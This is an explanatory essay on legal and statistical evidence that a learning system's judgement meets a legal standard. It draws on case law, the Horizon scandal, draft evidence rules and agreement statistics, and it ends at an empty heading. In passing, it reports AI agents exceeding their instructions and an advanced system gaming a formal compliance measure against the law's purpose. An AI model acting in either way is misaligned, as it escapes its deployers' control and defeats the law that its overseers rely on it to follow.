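# What evidence could show that a learning system's judgement meets a legal standard

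## Legal standards, learning systems and what would count as evidence

The law often requires someone to make a judgement before acting. A commander must judge that a target is lawful before attacking it, and a benefits office must judge whether a claimant qualifies before it pays or refuses. Software that learned its behaviour from data can now make such judgements, or do most of the analysis behind them. The question is what evidence would show that the software makes them reliably enough to meet the legal standard.

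An ordinary test does not settle whether a learning system's judgement meets a legal standard. A developer runs the system on thousands of cases that people have already decided and counts how often its answers differ from theirs. The count describes those past cases, but the next claimant, whose file was not in the test, has a legal right to a proper decision however well the system did for everybody else. Applying the count to that claimant requires assumptions that the test itself does not support: that new cases resemble the old ones, that the people who decided the old ones got them right and, often, that the system reached its answers in a way the law accepts.

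### Rules and standards

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A rule states in advance what counts as compliance, while applying a standard, such as "reasonable care", takes judgement. In *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes them by whether their content is set before people act, as with a rule, or afterwards, as with a standard.

Montana's traffic law has a rule and a standard in the same section. The Montana Code Annotated (2023), in *61-8-303. Speed restrictions*, sets a rule limiting speed to 80 miles an hour on interstate highways outside the larger towns, which police can check with a radar gun. Below that limit, drivers must also meet a standard: they may go no faster than is "reasonable and prudent under the conditions", given the traffic, visibility, weather and road.

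In 1996 Montana's speed statute set a standard but no numerical limit for drivers like Rudy Stanko. A patrol officer ticketed him for driving at 85 mph in a nearly new sports car on a dry, almost empty road. In *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998), the Montana Supreme Court asked the state's Attorney General what speed would have been lawful there. The Attorney General could not give one, and agreed that some 190 officers each applied their own judgement. The statute listed factors to consider, such as brakes, traffic and the width of the road, but did not say how to weigh them. The court struck down the speed provision as too vague to support a criminal charge.

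Anyone testing a "lawful speed" classifier in Montana that year would have had no firm standard to score it against, and possibly 190 different answer keys. Most legal standards are less bare, and courts apply them every day, but they pose a milder form of the same problem. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2024) sorts legal tasks by how easily a machine's work on them can be evaluated. Sorting requests for advice by area of law is fairly easy to evaluate, because lawyers mostly agree on the labels. Tasks that need judgement are much harder to evaluate, because there is often no single correct answer. Automating these tasks would also change legal work the most.

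A learning system can also turn a standard into a rule without anyone deciding that it should. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) put 25 questions about reasonable amounts to 26 language models, twenty times each, and compared the answers with a survey of 500 people, about half of whom gave a "reasonable" amount and the rest an "ideal" one. Most models answered 24 nearly every time when asked how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering for repairs, while people's answers varied much more. Overall, the models usually stayed within the range of human answers, but some gaps were large. The median answer for the number of days a government may detain an immigrant before removal was 10 among people and 90 among models.

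The study does not show that the models were legally wrong, because its questions gave almost no context and it compared the models' answers with lay opinion rather than correct law. The results still show why consistency can be misleading evidence. A system that always answers "24" is perfectly consistent, but that does not indicate that it has weighed anything about the particular tenant.

### A correct result, proper reasons or a particular decider

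Legal standards differ in what they demand of a judgement, and evidence that meets one demand may be worthless for another.

Some legal standards require a correct result. Montana's speed provision is almost purely of this kind. A driver complies if the speed was reasonable for the road, even if they chose it by luck. For a standard like this, a low error rate is direct evidence that a system meets it.

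Other standards require that a decision be made for proper reasons. *California SB 1120* (2024), a health insurance statute in AGORA's archive of AI laws, covers software that helps insurers review requests for treatment. The software must base its determination on the patient's own clinical history and circumstances, and not solely on a group dataset. A program that ignored the patient's history and circumstances and used only statistics for patients of the same age and diagnosis would break this law even if its answer was medically right.

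Afrouzi argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that even an AI system that accurately predicted a good judge's decisions would do so through correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, whereas a valid judicial decision must rest on rationales. If that is correct, no test score could qualify a machine as a judge. The argument depends on a contested view of what such systems do internally, and many official decisions require less than a judicial opinion. But it is hard to reject the more modest claim that an answer matching the judge's is not evidence that the grounds match too. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) gives a practical example. When the evidence is too weak to settle a fact, rules on the burden of proof determine which side loses. A system that simply picks the more likely story does not apply those rules, but it may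 still agree with the court most of the time.

Some laws require a particular person to make the decision. In 1973 the British government interned Gerry Adams in Northern Ireland under an order that the Secretary of State had the power to make, but the Secretary of State had not considered the case personally. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the law required the Secretary of State's personal consideration. The order was therefore invalid, the detention was unlawful, and Adams's two convictions for trying to escape from it could not stand. The result did not depend on whether Adams had been involved in terrorism. Orders made by a junior minister or a machine would have been just as invalid even if every decision had been correct.

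It is not always obvious that a law makes this demand. Adams's challenge came more than 40 years after the order. In a statement that Parallel Parliament reproduces under *Northern Ireland Troubles Bill* (2025), the British government has since objected that nobody had raised such a doubt in that time and that ministers had believed they were acting lawfully.

California's statute combines all three demands. Besides its requirement about the patient's own record, it lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and it makes insurers review the software's performance periodically to improve its accuracy. RISE Health, in *AI health insurance laws* (2026), counted seven states that passed similar laws in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen. Washington's law bars insurers from relying solely on AI to deny, delay or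 limit care and lets only qualified professionals make adverse determinations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Under laws like these, the software may still prepare the file and recommend an answer, so the professional and the software need to be tested together, including whether the professional ever disagrees with the software.

### How a learning system gets its behaviour

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) uses the standard textbook example, in which a program learns from correctly labelled pictures of dogs and cats and then labels pictures it has never seen.

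*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) describes how designers build systems that make decisions about people. The designers choose the features that describe each case (for a loan, say, the applicant's record of payments) and the possible labels ("safe" or "risky"). A learning algorithm then builds the function that assigns labels to cases, by adjusting the system's internal numbers until its answers score well on a large set of labelled examples. Many such systems first compute a score for the case and then compare it with a threshold. Large language models instead learn first to predict the next piece of text, and developers then train them further towards the answers they want. In both cases, nobody has written down the criterion that the finished system applies.

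Scantamburlo and colleagues give the usual statistical guarantee that a system's future error rates will, with high probability, be close to its error rates in the test. This guarantee depends entirely on future cases coming from the same probability distribution as the test cases.

Distribution shift is a difference between the cases on which developers trained or tested a system and the cases it is used on. In an example from the same chapter, a home pregnancy test that does well in a trial on teenagers may do worse on middle-aged women, even though the test itself is the same.

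Opacity means that people cannot tell from a system's workings why it gave an answer. The learned function may consist of billions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a reason a lawyer would recognise. A language model can write out reasons on request, but it is not clear that those reasons produced the decision. The law professor Eric Posner made this point in an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

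Some researchers think the worry about opacity is overdone. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites Nora Belrose and Quentin Pope, who argue that AI systems are white boxes compared with human minds. An engineer can inspect every number in a model and rerun the model on an altered case, and nobody can do either with a judge. But the numbers are of little use to a claimant who wants to know the grounds for a refusal.

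### An invented example: "unable to work"

Suppose a country pays a benefit to anyone who is "unable to work" because of illness or injury. For years, officials at its benefits agency have decided claims by reading an application form, medical reports and a work history. The agency now trains a system on those files and decisions, and wants it to decide new claims. The statute allows the agency to fully automate decisions, but requires each one to rest on the claimant's own circumstances.

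One claimant is a 58-year-old roofer with a damaged spine who can sit for an hour at a time and has never used a computer. Two experienced officials could read the same file and disagree about whether this person is unable to work.

The phrase has a real counterpart in American disability insurance, which the U.S. Supreme Court examined in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had lost disability benefits and argued that the government owed him a hearing before it stopped paying. The statute covered workers unable "to engage in any substantial gainful activity" because of a lasting medical condition. To qualify, a worker had to be unable to do the old job or any other substantial work in the national economy, given the worker's age, education and experience. This applied whether or not any nearby employer had a vacancy.

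The Court ruled against Eldridge, reasoning that procedures should be designed around the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". This gives some support to justifying a system by its error rate. But it does not mean that an individual has to accept an error. Eldridge could still have a full hearing afterwards, and back pay if he won.

### The form of the claim

Evidence needs a definite claim to support. The following sections use the claim that system S, in operating conditions C, makes judgement J with an error rate of at most p, shown with confidence c. For the benefits agency, the claim might be that the current version of the system, on first benefit claims filed by adults this year, decides whether the claimant is "unable to work" with an error rate of at most 5%, shown with 95% confidence, though each of the five terms still leaves something to specify.

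S has to specify the whole system, which includes the trained model, the score threshold, any instructions given to a language model, and any official who reviews the output. Moving the threshold can reduce wrongful refusals but increase wrongful awards, or the reverse, without any new training. Kapoor and colleagues note that small changes in the instructions to a language model can change its answers considerably. Strictly speaking, every update makes a new S, so someone has to decide which updates are small enough for the old evidence to still apply.

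C specifies the places, times, people and tasks for which the claim holds, but not whether the agency is still working within them. An epidemic could bring in claims for an illness that appears in no old file, and a court ruling could change what "unable" means while the claimants stay the same.

J is the letter that depends most on law. "Unable to work" might mean unable to do one's old job, any job, or any job within reach of home, and the choice changes the right answer in many files. The evidence needed also depends on what kind of standard J is. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) divides reasonableness tests into descriptive ones, which turn on what ordinary people think or understand, normative ones, which turn on values that may override popular opinion, and hybrids. A good survey could supply the correct answers for a descriptive test, but not for a normative one. J currently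 covers only the result, so if the law also requires proper reasons, either J must include them or the claim needs separate evidence about them.

The difficulty with p is deciding what to count. A single rate merges wrongful refusals with wrongful awards, and it can hide a group of claimants for whom the system does badly. The choice of denominator matters just as much. In *Mathews* the parties drew very different figures from the same procedure. Officials had reversed 58.6% of the decisions that claimants appealed after a first reconsideration. Reversals were 12.2% of all denials, or 3.3% excluding those that came quickly, at the reconsideration stage. The Court remarked that bare statistics rarely give a satisfactory measure of fairness. All three figures count only the errors that an appeal exposed. In the two lower figures, a sick claimant who gave up after the first letter counts as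 a correct refusal. None of the figures includes wrongful awards, because claimants don't appeal decisions to pay them.

Finally, c accounts only for chance in the selection of test cases. With c at 95%, a system whose true error rate exceeded p would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. The number of cases needed can be calculated, but the calculation assumes that the reference answers are correct and that the test cases are drawn from C. If either assumption is false, a larger test won't fix the problem. Statistics also can't determine how small p should be or how high c should be, so somebody has to choose them, and statutes rarely give a number.

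Four existing procedures gather evidence for similar claims. In a legal review of a new weapon, a state checks before use whether international law would forbid the weapon in some or all circumstances. An algorithmic impact assessment, also written before use, is a structured account of whom an automated decision system may affect and how its operator handles the risks. When approving medical AI, a regulator decides whether a manufacturer's evidence is good enough for a device to go on the market for a stated medical purpose. A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

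## What the law asks to be shown, by whom and how firmly

Some lawyers and philosophers argue that, for certain judgements, no error rate would be low enough. They think the law assigns these judgements to a human being, so a machine that got every case right would still not have made them. Where they are correct, evidence about p and c is irrelevant, so their argument has to be considered before any question about testing.

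### Judgements that the law addresses to people

The argument that humans must apply the law themselves is easiest to make in the law of war. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) places duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must hold back if they can expect the attack to cause civilian harm that is "excessive" compared with the military advantage they anticipate. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argued in a 2019 blog post that it is humans who apply these rules and must respect them. It concluded that an AI weapon beyond human control would be unlawful by its nature.

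The philosopher Peter Asaro argues in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the law requires a person to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, and that nobody can delegate this to an automated process. His reasons are that the two have no common unit and that the value of an advantage depends on what the commander is trying to achieve. On his view, a machine that gave the same answer as a good commander would still not meet the requirement, because no person would have done the weighing.

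*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian tax dispute, raised a similar point about administration. Pintarich owed a large sum, including interest. An official entered details into a template system, which produced a letter in the Deputy Commissioner's name. The letter offered to settle for a lump sum that, according to its text, included the interest. Pintarich paid on time. The tax office then said it had never agreed to cancel the interest, and that the official had not checked the letter before it went out.

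Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. Nobody had reached the conclusion in the letter, so there was no decision for Pintarich to enforce. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with technology that allows decisions to be made partly or wholly without human thought. Otherwise, Kerr warned, officials could disown what they had sent under their own names.

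Under the majority's test, a fully automated refusal by the benefits agency might not be a decision at all, which could leave the claimant with nothing to challenge, and an automated award might not bind the agency. Organisations that rely on automated systems have had less protection in private law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian case in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

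Legislatures can also remove the difficulty by treating a computer's decision as a person's, as Australia's social security and migration statutes do when they attribute certain decisions made by computer to the responsible official or minister. So the need for a mental process is a feature of particular laws rather than a limit on what machines can lawfully do.

European data protection law works in a similar way. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. But it allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises them and provides suitable safeguards. The invented benefits agency, whose statute allows full automation, could use the last exception if it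 were in Europe. Because its files contain health data, its statute would also have to serve a substantial public interest.

### Meeting a human duty with a machine's help

The usual reply is that the duty belongs to a human, but the human may have help in carrying it out. Commanders already rely on radar and on analysts they have never met, and benefits officials rely on blood tests they could not perform themselves. In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), the lawyer Marco Sassòli argued that the law of war binds the humans behind an autonomous weapon even if they act far from the attack and long before it. Their judgement lies in choosing which system to use, against which targets, where and for how long. On this account, proof of reliability matters a great deal because it makes relying on the system reasonable.

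The reply is most convincing for questions of fact. A commander who uses a well-tested classifier to tell tanks from buses is in much the same position as one who uses binoculars. The reply is less convincing for the weighing that concerned Asaro. A commander who releases a weapon for six hours must judge in advance that none of its attacks will cause excessive harm, without knowing who will be nearby. That may be possible for warships on the open sea. In a town, the commander would be approving attacks before anyone had seen what harm they would cause, and a low average error rate in recognising tanks would not show whether that harm would be excessive.

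The argument for a human decider also fits poorly with ordinary practice. The Secretary of State who should have considered Gerry Adams's case would have worked from a file prepared by civil servants, so personal consideration is compatible with heavy reliance on other people's work. In *Adams* the Secretary of State had not considered the case at all, and in *Pintarich* the official had not looked at the letter, so both cases count against leaving the human out but not against giving the human a better tool.

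So the argument succeeds for laws that specify who must decide, but it does not show that judgement in general cannot be tested. Much of the current law on weapons does not settle who must decide. The ICRC itself asks whether a weapon's design would prevent commanders from exercising the judgement that the law requires, and the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment".

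People who rely on a system are also answerable for its known failings. Blycha and colleagues argue that published incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions are now common enough for deployers to foresee such harm. A deployer therefore cannot escape liability by arguing that nobody could have predicted the particular act. If that is right, a commander or agency that wants to rely on a tool's proven reliability needs to know how the tool fails as well as how often.

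### Testing the person and the machine together

When an official makes the final decision with a machine's help, S is the official and the machine together. Results for the machine alone can mislead because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's answer even when their own information should lead them to reject it.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were about 80% and 20%. Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misclassified more than half of the images for which their independent judgement was most needed.

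Human review does not necessarily reduce errors, because an official can change right answers as well as wrong ones. Let e be the machine's error rate, d the share of its wrong answers that the official corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the official wrongly changes. The combined error rate is then e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w. Suppose the benefits system is wrong in 5% of cases, and the official corrects a fifth of those errors but wrongly changes 2% of the right answers. The combined error rate is 4% + 1.9% = 5.9%, higher than the machine's 5% alone. At this error rate, the official has to correct 19% of the machine's errors to offset every 1% of right answers wrongly changed, because the machine gives nineteen times as many right answers as wrong ones.

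If a standard requires only a correct result, the pair's error rate is what matters, and the agency might do better without the official. If the law requires a human decision, the agency cannot remove the official, and d matters in its own right because an official who corrects almost none of the machine's errors is not really deciding anything.

How often officials overrule the system is hard to interpret as evidence that they are making the decisions themselves. A rate of 1% could mean that the officials are not paying attention or that the system is excellent. A better test is to plant wrong recommendations among trial files, as Dratsch and colleagues did, and see how many the officials catch. The agency could also have some officials decide the same files without seeing any recommendations, to measure how much the recommendations influence officials' decisions.

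SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores, argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the bank decided on each loan. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A process may therefore fall under the article even if a human makes the final decision, and statistics on how often that human departs from the score can help settle whether it does.

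### Who has to prove that a computer works

One side bears the burden of proof, and the standard of proof sets how strong its evidence must be. English law changed the burden for computer evidence in 2000, and the Post Office prosecutions show how much that burden can affect a case.

The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes how the law on computer evidence has changed. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's contents. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section. According to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*, the Post Office had argued for repeal. Since 2000 courts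 have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone shows that it may not have been. If someone does, the burden moves back to the party relying on the computer.

Horizon, the Post Office's branch accounting system, sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist, and the Post Office held the sub-postmasters who ran the branches responsible for them. Between 1999 and 2015, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon, compared with 90 convictions in the previous eleven years. In 2019 the High Court found in *Bates v Post Office* that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Parliament quashed the convictions by statute in May 2024.

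In principle the presumption was easy to rebut, since a defendant had to show only that the software might have gone wrong. But the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the evidence of faults, and a sub-postmaster with an unexplained shortfall could do little more than deny taking the money. The most telling evidence was that convictions had risen to more than six times their earlier yearly rate, which suggested that something other than sub-postmasters' honesty had changed. Each court was trying one defendant, so this pattern did not appear in any single case.

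The operator of a faulty system may also have little reason to look for faults. Hicks (2022), in *Transparency, Compliance, And Contestability When Code Is(n't) Law*, points out that when the people a system harms bear the losses from its errors, the operator has a perverse incentive not to spend money on reliability. Hicks therefore favours giving outsiders technical records they can use to contest a system, rather than audits that merely assure them it complies.

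The presumption was only part of what went wrong. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports the government's view that the miscarriages of justice came from deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and that a new rule would not stop a party from misleading a court. The old rule was not much protection either. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working properly. Putting the burden of proof on the operator achieves little if almost any evidence is enough to meet it.

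Reform has been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on the presumption that computers work correctly. It suggested that any reform should cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but exclude breathalyser readouts and reports of data extracted from mobile phones. Courts handle so much computer evidence that requiring full proof in every case could halt routine prosecutions. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI in criminal justice, argued in response that the presumption about computers undermines the presumption of innocence. It proposed putting the burden on the prosecution, with three tiers of scrutiny.

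The presumption was still law in March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate in which Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said the review seemed to be in the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Kidron asked how people harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports that a minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the matter to a "logical conclusion".

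The presumption has a deeper flaw when applied to a learning system. Horizon was supposed to add up transactions, so a false shortfall meant that it was not working correctly. But a classifier with a 5% error rate is working as its developers built it even when it gives a wrong answer. Presuming that it "operated correctly" therefore rules out tampering and a server crash, but does not help establish whether the roofer with the damaged spine can work.

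In the benefits case, a tribunal can reasonably ask the roofer to prove facts about the injury, which the roofer knows best. But only the agency has the other claimants' files, so the roofer should not bear the burden of proving that the system is unreliable for manual workers over 55. If the agency wants the tribunal to give weight to the system's answer, it should have to show the error rate for claimants like this one. A tribunal that ignores the system's answer and decides the claim afresh doesn't need that evidence.

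### What American courts ask of expert evidence

American courts have a more developed account of what reliability evidence should contain. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide when scientific testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear. It told trial judges to consider whether the expert's technique could be tested and had been, whether other scientists had reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate was, whether standards governed its use, and whether the relevant scientists generally accepted it. The list is flexible, and the Court did not say what error rate would be too high.

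Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to show that it is more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. If the expert relies on an AI tool, the judge examines the tool too. But the rule does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of a facial recognition match presented by a witness who merely "pressed the button" and has no idea how the system works.

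The committee, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs, drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's tests to the machine's output. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft for comment, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, said that parties were already using AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

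In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft but did not send it forward. Under the new version, a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output, and a judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The draft note to judges suggests that this proof might be convincing validation tests and objective studies that indicate a "low rate of error".

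The note also lists what judges should usually consider, and much of it would suit many uses of AI outside the courtroom. Judges should ask whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances. They should check whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system. They should also consider whether the opposing party, unlike the sub-postmasters, has access to the system, for instance through a research licence.

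Under the note, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not shown the method to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe the training and by showing, for example through validation studies, that the process has a low error rate. The draft would therefore let good test results replace an explanation, at least when the question is whether a jury may hear the evidence. Test results could not replace an explanation under a law that gives people a right to reasons.

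The rule may never take effect. The committee planned to hear from technology experts in the autumn, and LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is needed. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the rule's earliest possible start more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

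Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) carries the abstract of an article in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin makes a rival proposal, to treat AI statements as hearsay. Witnesses generally cannot repeat in court what another person told them, and Bellin would extend that rule, with its exceptions, to what an AI told them. The committee considered hearsay a poor fit because the remedy for hearsay is to cross-examine the speaker, which is impossible with an AI process. Bellin's approach would still keep out a police officer's report that ChatGPT had identified the culprit, unless an exception applied. But for a system that makes thousands of similar decisions, the committee's approach is more useful because it requires evidence about how the system performs.

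### Can "sufficient" become a number?

The draft note does not specify how low a "low rate of error" must be. The ICRC likewise calls the minimum reliability of AI in weapons a crucial question that the law of war does not clearly answer. Phrases such as "sufficient confidence", or the "reasonable assurance" that American law requires for medical devices, do not specify a threshold either.

Judges can sometimes put a number on a standard of proof, but they disagree about what it should be. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein reported a poll that asked federal judges in his New York district what probability "beyond a reasonable doubt" represents. Those who gave a figure put it between 76% and 95%. The judge with the lowest figure would accept almost five times as much doubt as the judge with the highest.

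A threshold can also come from comparing the harm done by the two possible mistakes. Suppose that wrongly refusing a claimant is k times as bad as wrongly paying one, and that q is the probability that this claimant is able to work. Refusing then has an expected harm of k(1 − q), and paying has an expected harm of q, so refusing is better only if q is greater than k/(k + 1). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which matches the "more likely than not" standard of civil law. If a wrongful refusal is ten times as bad, the threshold is about 91%. No test can supply k, because it is a judgement about values.

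The standard of proof sets a threshold for deciding one claim, which is different from an acceptable error rate for the system. If 1,000 claimants each have a 60% probability of being unable to work, and the law pays anyone who is more likely than not to qualify, the agency should pay all of them. About 400 of those payments will go to people who could in fact work, even though the agency applied the standard correctly. An agency therefore cannot derive an acceptable error rate from the legal standard for individual claims, and it has to say whether an "error" means a wrong view of the facts or a wrong application of the law to the evidence.

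A court's standard of proof is also different from c. Setting c at 95% limits how often an unreliable system would pass the test, but it does not mean that a system that passed has a 95% probability of being reliable. That probability also depends on how plausible the claim was before the test. A judge who asks whether a system is "more likely than not" reliable is asking about that probability, and so needs to know more than the test result.

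Some lawyers would prefer that the law not put a number on the standard of proof. Laurence Tribe argued in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) that quantifying reasonable doubt would mean openly accepting the conviction of some innocent people. This objection is strong in a jury trial, where the jurors consider one defendant and can keep asking for certainty. It is much weaker for a learning system. The benefits system has an error rate whether or not anyone announces it, and someone, probably an engineer if the law sets no number, has already chosen its score threshold.

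The developer should report what is technically achievable, such as how many wrongful awards it would take to prevent each wrongful refusal. But the developer has an interest in choosing a number its product can meet, and it has no authority to decide how much a sick person's income matters. For a benefit, the legislature or an accountable minister should set the number, and the courts should be able to review it.

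The minister could set the acceptable error rate at that of the officials whom the system would replace, which the law already tolerates, but equal error rates may not mean equal harm. Different officials make different mistakes, so a claimant whom one official refuses may do better with another, while a system can make the same mistake for every roofer in the country. The minister should fix the acceptable rate before the test, because afterwards it would be easy to choose one just above the rate the system achieved.

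## Fixing the correct answer when lawyers and experts disagree

A tester counts a system's errors by comparing its answers with reference answers, which the tester treats as correct. For the benefits agency, someone must first decide whether each claimant in the test was "unable to work". The agency could infer this from what later happened to the claimant, use an appeal tribunal's decision, ask a panel of experts, or write scoring rules and apply them to each file. All four methods produce some wrong reference answers, which can make a system look better or worse than it is.

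### Where reference answers come from

Later facts can mislead, even though they look like the most objective source, because the decision itself affects what happens next. A refused claimant who is working full time a year later may seem to have been rightly refused, but may have taken the job for lack of income and made the injury worse. A claimant who receives the benefit has less reason to look for work. The agency never finds out what either would have done if it had decided the other way. In medicine, testers can sometimes carry out a fuller examination than the device does, as they did in the eye-disease trial described in the section on medical AI, but no examination can settle whether a roofer could have held down an office job.

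Later facts may also be irrelevant to the legal question. The law of war's ban on excessive civilian harm, known as the proportionality rule, covers harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" (quoted in Chatham House, 2018). JINSA, an American policy institute, explains that the "reasonable commander test" therefore depends on whether the commander's assessment was reasonable at the time of the attack, not on the outcome. Suppose one commander checks carefully, reasonably concludes that a building is empty, and kills a family sheltering in the cellar. Another attacks expecting to kill dozens of civilians for a trivial gain, but they happen to have left. A tester who judged the attacks by the number of deaths would wrongly fault the first commander and clear the second.

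Appeal outcomes have legal authority but, like the reversal rates in *Mathews*, they miss every error that nobody appealed. Suppose the agency refuses 1,000 claims, 100 claimants appeal and 50 of them win. The share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 5%, if everyone who did not appeal was able to work, to 95%, if none of them was. Neither extreme is plausible, but the appeals alone cannot narrow the range because the claimants who appeal are not a random sample. Some claimants don't appeal because they expect to lose, and others because they are too ill to fill in the form.

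A tribunal may also be deciding on different facts from those the system saw, because it has new medical reports or the claimant's condition has worsened. Some courts ask only whether the original decision was reasonable, so they uphold decisions they would not have made themselves. If evaluators treat every upheld decision as correct, they will mark a system wrong for reaching the answer the judges would have preferred.

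A panel of experts can decide any file, including those nobody appealed, using exactly the information the system had. Experts disagree, but a majority vote helps if their mistakes are independent. If each of three experts is right 80% of the time, the majority is right in 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of cases. With five experts the figure is 94.2%, which still leaves almost 6% of the reference answers wrong. The benefit shrinks if the experts tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all learned from the same manual. The calculation also assumes that every file has a correct answer.

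If only one expert labels a set of texts, the labels cannot be used to estimate how often a second lawyer would have labelled them differently. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault (2026), in *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment*, tested an AI agent that scores texts for compliance with Canadian and Quebec law. On fifteen texts labelled by a single annotator, the agent separated every compliant text from every non-compliant one. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault also ask what such a small test with one annotator can support.

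Written scoring rules are consistent and easy to apply, but they turn a standard into a rule before the test begins. A checklist might count claimants as unable to work if they cannot sit for two hours at a time. The roofer with the damaged spine, who can manage one hour, would then count as unable to work, but might not if the threshold were 45 minutes. The statute contains neither threshold. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) adds that once developers treat a formal measure of compliance as the target, an advanced system may satisfy the wording while defeating the law's purpose. Scoring the system on the law's purpose instead would bring back the disagreements that the checklist was meant to avoid.

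### Measuring agreement between experts

Suppose two benefits officials separately decide the same 100 files. Each grants 80 claims, and they agree on 80 of the files. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because officials who grant most claims will often agree by chance. If each granted 80% of claims at random, both would grant in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of files and both would refuse in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they would agree on 68%.

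Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement that two people achieve beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two officials, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The officials agree on 80% of claims, but much less often on refusals. They both grant 70 claims and both refuse 10. Of the other 20, each official grants 10 that the other refuses. Each therefore refuses 20 claimants, half of whom the other would have paid.

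Raw agreement can also make a useless system look good. A program that granted every claim without reading it would agree with each official on 80% of the files, as often as the officials agree with each other, but its kappa would be zero.

Kappa can also mislead, because it depends on the mix of cases. If each official granted only half of the claims and they still agreed on 80%, kappa would be 0.6. A higher kappa in one region therefore doesn't show that its officials are more careful. A high kappa also doesn't show that officials are right, since two officials who both distrust claims about back pain will agree closely.

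### How wrong reference answers distort the error rate

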